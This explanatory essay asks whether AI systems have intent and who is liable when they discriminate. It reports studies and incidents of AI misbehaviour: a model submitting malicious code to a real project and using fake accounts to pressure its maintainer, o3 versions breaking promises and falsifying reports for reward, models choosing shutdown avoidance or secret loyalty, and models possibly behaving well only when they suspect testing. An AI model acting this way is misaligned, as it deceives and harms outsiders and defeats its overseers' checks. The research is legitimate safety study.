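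They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot's character may say that it has thought of an object when the model has not picked one. If the user reruns the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. A chatbot could likewise say that it has a plan when the model has not made one, and Bratman would not count that as an intention. The case would be different if the model had written the object or the plan in notes that it consulted later.

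Role-play can have real consequences. Unlike an actor playing a blackmailer, an AI agent playing one can send actual threats if it has access to email. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a chatbot playing a character that is trying to survive could do as much harm as something that really wanted to survive.

On a related view, later training selects one persona from the many that a base model can produce. Developers reward answers that suit a helpful assistant, which makes that character far more likely than the rest. The theatrical comparison then fits less well, because an actor has aims apart from the role and the model may not. A character that appears in nearly every conversation, and responds to obstacles in the same way each time, could satisfy the functional definition quite well.

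The functional test can also help distinguish a character's aim from the model's. A developer could have the hiring agent play a cautious personnel officer in one trial and an impatient company founder in another, under the same scoring rule. If only the personnel officer favours nearby applicants, and stops doing so when the company guarantees that hires will stay, the aim belongs to that character. If every character does this, the aim more plausibly belongs to the model. The difference matters to the developer because a new prompt could remove a character's aim but leave the model's in place.

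## What do experiments show about goals inside trained models?

If intent means choosing and adapting actions to bring about an outcome, experiments can test the claim that a model has none. Researchers can change the information a model has, the data it was trained on, or the evidence it gets about what a grader will reward, then check whether its choices change as they would if it were pursuing a goal.

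Earlier research on apes shows how such work can go wrong. In the 1970s several groups tried to teach chimpanzees sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about two things she saw. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs mirrored what a teacher had just signed.

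In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compare ape-language research with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They argue that ape-language researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes. A study can meet their objection if it defines what it is looking for and includes a comparison that could have counted against its claim.

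### Does a model act on consistent beliefs?

Pursuing a goal also requires judging the situation. A doctor who wants to avoid missing a disease, for example, has to judge how likely the patient is to have it. If a model's judgement changed every time someone reworded the question, its aims would explain little about its choices.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of problem. Models had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, work out whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and predict which condition of a social science experiment would give the higher result. Each kind had 500 cases, and the researchers asked 16 separate questions about every case, 3 about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

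Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above one third, that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points or lose one. Someone who only wanted the best average result would treat all three alike.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers about a case. For each yes-or-no decision they used the formula

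ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)).

Here α reflects how readily the model answers yes to that question, and β how strongly its answer depends on the belief. They required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always made yes more likely. After fitting the formula on some cases, they estimated z for a new case from some of the model's answers and used that estimate to predict its remaining answers.

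For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They remained accurate for types of decision and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. They were much less accurate for weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent choice worded differently. This inconsistency was largely absent in the strongest model.

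This answers the objection about anecdotes, since the formula could have failed and often did for the weaker models. It is less clear that the number should be called a belief. A hospital's risk calculator that calculated one probability and compared it with a threshold would pass this test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. In many of the decisions, the prompts also told the models what to aim for, so the study shows that capable models can pursue a given aim consistently, but not that they have aims of their own.

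The beliefs also depended partly on the individual conversation. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If aims behave similarly, a model could have an aim in one conversation but not in the next.

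### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model, which writes one token at a time, can work towards something further ahead. They looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit".

The researchers used another network to break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

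To test whether the model used the possible rhymes it had registered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence of planning on a small scale, because changing the intended ending also changed the words that led to it. The model probably learned this from people, since poets choose words with a rhyme in mind and a model has to anticipate the rhyme to predict their lines well. Training a model to imitate people who plan can therefore teach it to plan. But the plan covered only one line, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study therefore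 doesn't show how often models plan or how far ahead.

The same work supports Vallor's claim that models make up explanations after the fact. When the researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But Claude said it had carried the one, the method taught in school, when they asked how it had done the sum. It had probably copied that explanation from human text.

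Later in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether a model can tell a word it meant to write from one that someone else put in its reply. In one test, he gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word it brought to mind, and inserted "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called it an accident.

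Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared. This time the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The conversation was the same in both versions, so the model's answer depended partly on its own earlier state, and not only on how people usually respond to an odd word.

This is at best a modest form of self-knowledge. The model was wrong to accept "bread" as its own choice, since Lindsey had written it. In another test, models had to notice and name an inserted concept, and the best one succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. A model's statements about its intentions may therefore contain some information about its internal state, but they are unreliable.

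### Goals learned from stories

People have written a lot about machines that deceive their makers and refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this writing may learn that an AI is supposed to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different versions of the same text.

One version of the training data was ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9 percent of the documents to get rid of most discussion of AI and most stories about evil machines. For two more, they kept the ordinary text and added documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

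They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The harmful action always offered some practical advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

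| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is better evidence for the origin claim than a correlation between a model's opinions and its training text, because the researchers changed the text. The second row is the most relevant to human influence, since other language models wrote the added documents. Because each version was expensive to train, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

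All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, which reduced the differences between them but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

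A model can have an aim even if it learned that aim from people. Stories in which an AI tries to prevent its own shutdown, for example, can teach a model to choose the same way. The models trained on added documents about well-behaved AI also made better choices in situations those documents didn't cover, so they weren't just repeating particular passages.

The experiment therefore weakens the argument that a model has no intent because its behaviour came from us, but it doesn't show that these models had goals. The models only chose between two written answers, which a base model could do by predicting what an AI in a story would do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured inclinations and that their models were too limited to carry out such plans.

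### Goals learned from reward

Training a model on checked results could give it an aim its developers never wanted, such as scoring well with whatever grades its work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this aim reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A well-known program for a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles. This was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of reward. A model that solves a problem honestly only because it expects the grader to catch any cheating is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers wanted.

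Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader usually behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and transcripts of meetings. In the documents for one copy, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both styles work equally well. If R is the share of programs in which the model uses mainly single quotation marks, the size of its lean towards the grader is

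R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single).

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over users' preferences. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have followed it to help users, on the assumption that they shared it.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think this model had not learned its preference well, partly because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

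They then used the method on four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little across versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about anyone's preferences.

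Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
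|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the percentages, because training on so much text about honesty seems to have made the early version keep more promises regardless of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

This comes close to a direct test of functional intent. The promise and the task were the same in both conditions, but the late version's behaviour depended heavily on which action it believed would earn a reward. Both versions had the same pretraining, so human text alone can't explain the difference between them. People try to please examiners, and the model may first have learned the idea from human text, but training with rewards made it matter much more to the model's behaviour.

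These results call for caution because the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Late versions might also have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted well for the results. These versions had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on checked results. The effect didn't appear there either. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI's training may differ in ways that matter. But it seems training on checked results doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

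Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. This happened even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

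### Why an unwanted trait can spread

No developer has to reward a trait deliberately for it to become common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's relative frequency, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if w is higher on average for answers with the trait than for those without it. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the growth of flattery is a special case.

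Suppose, using invented figures, that a model thinks about the grader in 10 percent of its attempts, and that those attempts pass 60 percent of the time while the others pass 50 percent. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate, the odds that an attempt involves thinking about the grader rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. The share of attempts that involve it grows from 10 percent to 12 percent after one round, 41 percent after ten and 81 percent after twenty.

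Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. For example, a trick for sorting lists doesn't help with a chemistry problem, but working out what the grader rewards could help with both.

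If this is right, developers can't rely on variety alone to prevent the problem. But the mathematics also applies to stylistic habits, such as a fondness for semicolons. It explains how a trait spreads once it is linked to reward, but we need other evidence to tell whether the trait is a goal. Højmark and colleagues' experiment provides some, since a mere habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader.

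### A model that deceived outsiders

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

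In the most serious run of a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI acknowledged that how it set up the test had partly made the behaviour possible.

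On its own, this is the kind of striking anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warn about. A follow-up study from the same institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides the missing comparisons. The researchers restarted the run just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and added information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

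As researchers added more to the model's notes, it increasingly said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 additions. When the notes also explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays. Most of the other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said it would hurt someone.

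The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main explanation in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. Several other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

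Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often decided, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Careless reasoning should sometimes have led it to the opposite conclusion, but all the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found made it seem acceptable to continue. They suspect the motive was to complete the task, but describe their evidence that training caused the bias as indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents it investigated.

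Summerfield and colleagues' warning about human traits still applies to the word "motivated". A sceptic could say that the model may just have continued one kind of text during a hacking exercise and another when asked about ethics, with no single agent hiding its knowledge from itself. This would be hard to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models are consistent, but they studied single decisions, and models may be less consistent over long tasks.

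The model could still have been aiming to complete the exercise, since functional intent doesn't require consistent views about harm. If so, deceiving the maintainer was a means, and harm to the maintainer was a side effect. Giving the model the protected data halfway through would test this more directly. If it then abandoned the attack, that would suggest it had attacked only to get the data.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Their training may have improved, or they may have realised that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises. The newer models considered this much more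 often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. If the newer models behaved well because they expected to be graded, they were reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, and might behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

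## If a system has no intent, can it discriminate, and who is responsible?

Patrick Charlier and Hugues Bersini may mean different things by "racist". Bersini means an attitude, such as negative feelings towards foreigners. Charlier doesn't define the word in the one sentence The Brussels Times quotes from him. But his organisation opened 757 files on racial discrimination in 2025, many about employment, and he could reasonably call a system racist because it treats people of some origins worse. A system could be racist in that sense without having the attitude Bersini means.

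They would still disagree about the consequences of calling AI racist. Bersini says that doing so absolves software developers, "who are the only ones truly responsible".

### Attitudes and effects

Bersini's definition resembles one that the philosopher Jorge Garcia defended in 1996. For Garcia, racism is ill will towards people because of their race, or a failure to care about them as one should. A landlord who turns away Black tenants out of contempt is racist even if they all find better flats. People usually think of prejudice as an attitude too. The psychologist Gordon Allport described it in 1954 as an antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalisation, and a model could learn the generalisation without the antipathy.

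In 1967 Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton used the term "institutional racism" for harm that doesn't depend on anyone's hatred. They contrasted the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, with the hundreds of Black babies who died there each year because they lacked food, shelter and medical care. Those deaths resulted from the way institutions normally worked.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Larry Alexander argued in 1992 that the clearest cases are wrong because the discriminator mistakenly judges some people to have less moral worth. Deborah Hellman (2008) argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what an act means in its society, not on what anyone intended. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2014) holds that it is wrong because it leaves people worse off.

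The program that predicts whom a company's former recruiters would have chosen rejects one minority more often as a result. It has no ill will, but the recruiters may have had some. Garcia allows that an institution can be racist if the ill will of its people shapes how it operates, and one could say the same of the program. On his account, the more faithfully the program reflects prejudiced recruiters, the stronger the case for calling it racist. Bersini, by contrast, treats the fact that AI is a reflection as a reason not to call it racist.

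A hiring program that rejects people with long commutes because they tend to leave sooner may not result from anyone's ill will, and it probably doesn't demean anyone in Hellman's sense. Google's advice to people alone with an Indian companion does seem demeaning, because it treats a nationality as a sign of danger. An Indian reader would have reason to feel insulted regardless of what produced the advice.

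Only an account based on harm clearly covers the commuting rule. But almost every selection rule leaves some group worse off. An eyesight test for pilots excludes more old people than young ones, and few would call it wrong. So a harm-based account also has to explain when a disadvantage is justified, as legislators and courts have had to do.

### Two kinds of discrimination in law

American employment lawsuits under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 have relied on two theories for more than fifty years, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

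The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid departments in North Carolina, where 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts the Court's holding that such a requirement can be illegal regardless of the employer's intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. Employers can defend a rule by showing that it is a business necessity, which Duke Power could not do.

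Suppose that the hiring agent that favours people who live near the office has 1,000 applicants, 300 of them from the minority, and that it hires 10 of those 300 and 90 of the other 700. The success rates are 3.3 and 12.9 percent, so the minority's rate is about a quarter of the other applicants'. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, generally regards a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact, under guidelines from 1978. The employer could reply that 80 of its 100 recruits now stay for a year, compared with 60 before. The rejected applicants could still win by showing that another policy, perhaps paying for travel, would keep as many people and exclude fewer of the minority.

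European Union law makes a similar distinction, but intent matters less. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is the use of an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Neither definition mentions intent. In *Dekker* (1990), a sex discrimination case, a Dutch employer had turned down a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The employer's motive was financial rather than hostility to women, but the European Court of Justice ruled that the refusal was direct discrimination and that the employer's liability did not depend on fault.

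### "It only reflects the data"

A company accused of disparate impact gains little by replying that its software only reflects the data, because it is admitting that the pattern exists and explaining its cause. Duke Power lost its case even though its diploma rule also reflected a real history of segregated and unequal schools.

Data can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The Law Commission of England and Wales gives an American example in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). A healthcare algorithm used patients' past spending to estimate how much care they needed. Black and white patients who had spent the same amount did not necessarily have the same needs, so the algorithm flagged a smaller share of very sick Black patients than of very sick white patients, even though it may have reflected the spending records perfectly.

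The reply works better against a charge of disparate treatment, but it can still fail. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay almost 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct and nobody disliked women, but the Supreme Court still found illegal discrimination because the rule treated individual women according to their sex. A hiring program that marks women down because the data show that women leave sooner would presumably be illegal for the same reason.

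The reply therefore helps mainly when the program doesn't use race or sex directly and nobody chose it to exclude a group. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for government jobs, although over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. The Court reasoned that legislators had passed the law in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. This distinction resembles the functional test for intent, which also separates aims from side effects.

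A program that marks minority applicants down to match the decisions of prejudiced recruiters is a harder case, because it does have functional intent. But American courts have looked for discriminatory intent in people, and the company's current managers may not have wanted or even noticed the pattern. Disparate impact has mattered so much for software because it lets applicants sue without identifying a person who intended to discriminate.

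### The American retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the United States to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies must give such cases low priority and review their pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments.

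That September an internal memo told EEOC staff to close nearly all complaints based only on unintentional discrimination by the end of the month, Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported. The workers received letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. One of them sued the agency in October, arguing that the law requires it to investigate. The EEOC has also cut many of its statisticians and labour economists, who are critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring software, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

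On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because employers could be liable under them for unequal outcomes "without regard to the employer's likely intent". The department's lawyers would still accept unequal effects as evidence of intent. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes them describing disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only when the effects strongly suggest intent.

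Such a rule could apply to a manager who hides a prejudice behind a height requirement, but it would do little about a program that excludes a group without anyone wanting it to. Bersini's statement that AI has no intentions, which he made to keep attention on developers, would then help protect developers and their customers.

The government mainly argues that the guidelines pushed employers to discriminate by race to avoid lawsuits. This is a real danger, since the employer in the example could fix its ratio by adding points to every minority applicant's score, which would be disparate treatment. But it could also stop considering anyone's commute, which would treat nobody differently because of race. The argument is therefore stronger against some remedies than against checking for unequal effects.

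Employers can still be sued. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists eight states that have kept or expanded disparate-impact liability, including California, New York and Illinois. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

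### Mobley v. Workday

A private lawsuit is testing whether the maker of a hiring tool can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency.

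In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that employers had delegated a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates, to Workday's tools, so the company could be liable as their agent. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

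Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and these rulings don't decide whether they do, but they show that the outcome of a claim can depend on the legal theory behind it. If the Justice Department's view of disparate impact became law, Mobley's race claim would need the evidence of intent that Judge Lin found missing.

### Duties before anyone complains

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a preventive approach to recruitment software, which it classes as high-risk. Providers must assess risks, examine their training data for bias and make human oversight possible, while employers must monitor the tools they use. None of these duties depends on proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.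 The older rules on direct and indirect discrimination already apply to software.

Applicants may still find those rules hard to use. Nadine Brauns, who works on policy at Unia, told The Brussels Times that automated systems make discrimination harder to prove because it is less clear which criteria influenced a decision. Unia has received few complaints about algorithms so far. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law at the University of Namur, says that conventional algorithms can discriminate without meeting the Act's definition of AI. In her example, an administration sets a program to look for fraud in a poor neighbourhood, and its residents face more inspections than people in richer areas.

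### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American legal scholars Ayres and Balkin propose a general solution for laws that require intent. They accept that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, and worry that companies could escape liability by using such programs. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts on someone's behalf and creates risks for others. They argue that the people and companies that design, train and use the program should be responsible for those risks, and that replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

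Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods from existing law. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, as they already do with people who injure others. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose of a human being, courts can instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If a stricter rule already applies to people, it should apply to AI as well.

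Ayres and Balkin argue that courts examine a person's actual state of mind to protect human liberty. A journalist who could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake about a politician might stop writing about politicians. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit won't scare it into silence. They therefore compare a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of crimes to a badly designed product. They would ask whether its makers took reasonable steps, such as testing and filtering, to reduce the risk, rather than whether the chatbot knew the claims were false.

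They apply the idea to defamation and copyright but not to discrimination. In hiring, any company that tested the commuting rule would see the minority's share fall. A court that presumed a program intends whatever is foreseeable would therefore treat the fall as intended, although on the functional test it is only a side effect. The employer could then lose the defence of business necessity, which applies to disparate impact but not to disparate treatment.

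A test of whether the company acted reasonably seems to fit hiring better, but it is weaker than disparate impact, under which even a careful employer can be held liable. Ayres and Balkin would keep stricter rules where they exist, so their proposal would add the most if courts adopted the Justice Department's view and began to require intent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the evidence of goals in AI agents more seriously. They cite experiments on goal persistence and propose factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would not make AI a legal person, and identifiable people and organisations, such as developers and users, would still be liable. Both proposals hold humans responsible for what AI does, though they disagree about whether AI can act intentionally.

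### When the law requires a guilty mind

English criminal law shows what can happen without such a proposal. In *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more investors to sign, so it starts making them. No employee reads the messages. Misleading investors in this way is a crime if done knowingly or recklessly, but the system can't be guilty because it is not a legal person, and the company may not have known about any particular statement. Prosecutors could try to show that the company was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If they failed, nobody would be criminally liable.

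On the functional definition, this system intends to mislead, because it makes false statements to get signatures. The gap therefore arises because any intent belongs to a system that a court can't convict, not because the system lacks intent.

Ayres and Balkin would close the gap by asking whether the company behaved reasonably. Their argument that a program has no liberty to lose is less persuasive when a manager could go to prison for what the program wrote, because the requirement of a guilty mind exists partly to protect people in that position. An objective standard is easier to defend for fines and compensation.

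The Law Commission doesn't assume that every gap in liability needs filling, since people also cause some harms for which nobody is liable. It also doubts that companies can always claim AI's behaviour was unforeseeable. It discusses a cleaning robot that injures a baby for unknown reasons after passing every safety test. Negligence law requires only that the general risk was foreseeable, not the exact cause, and the Commission says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers might still avoid liability if they had taken all reasonable precautions.

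### Who is absolved?

Experiments partly support Bersini's worry, but also the opposite one. Minjoo Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more, and the company involved less, when the AI seemed to have a more humanlike mind. But Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in a series of studies that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by sex in hiring than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company liable. This was mainly because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. Telling the public that AI has no intentions may therefore also help companies avoid blame.

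Neither effect is logically necessary. An owner who knows that their dog is vicious has more responsibility for it. Employers are often liable for discrimination by their staff, even though the staff clearly have intentions of their own. Similarly, a report that a hiring tool is racist could serve as a warning to its developer, who would then have less excuse for selling it unchanged.

Attributing intent to an AI excuses the people responsible for it only if the AI is held responsible instead of them. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. In the resulting case in 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay. The Law Commission warns that giving AI systems legal personality could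 turn them into "liability shields" for developers. Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations and temples can be legal persons but act through human officeholders whom courts can question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

The mirror metaphor can imply that everyone shares the blame for a biased tool. If the tool reflects "our humanity", everyone contributed to it, including people who once posted a comment online and the applicants it rejects. Bersini doesn't draw that conclusion, since he holds developers responsible. But developers wrote very little of the text their models learn from, so his position fits awkwardly with his metaphor. He needs the further premise that responsibility depends on what people could foresee and control, not on whose words the model copied.

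If a system has no intent, developers bear much of the responsibility for what it does, because they choose the data, the reward and the tests. Employers are also responsible, because they decide whether to use a tool and whether to keep using it after seeing the results. According to the Law Commission, a recruiter who relies on a biased recommendation can discriminate unlawfully without knowing it. In experiments, people who reviewed applicants mostly followed biased recommendations, so putting a reviewer at the end of the process may give a company someone to blame without protecting applicants much.

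The safety advice Google's AI Overview gave about people of different nationalities shows why control over a system's answers is a better guide to responsibility than the origin of its text. Thousands of people may have written the sentences behind the advice, but Google, unlike them, could change what the AI Overview told users. Google said it had fixed the problem, but Capoccia reported on 28 August 2026 that some of the answers were still discriminatory.
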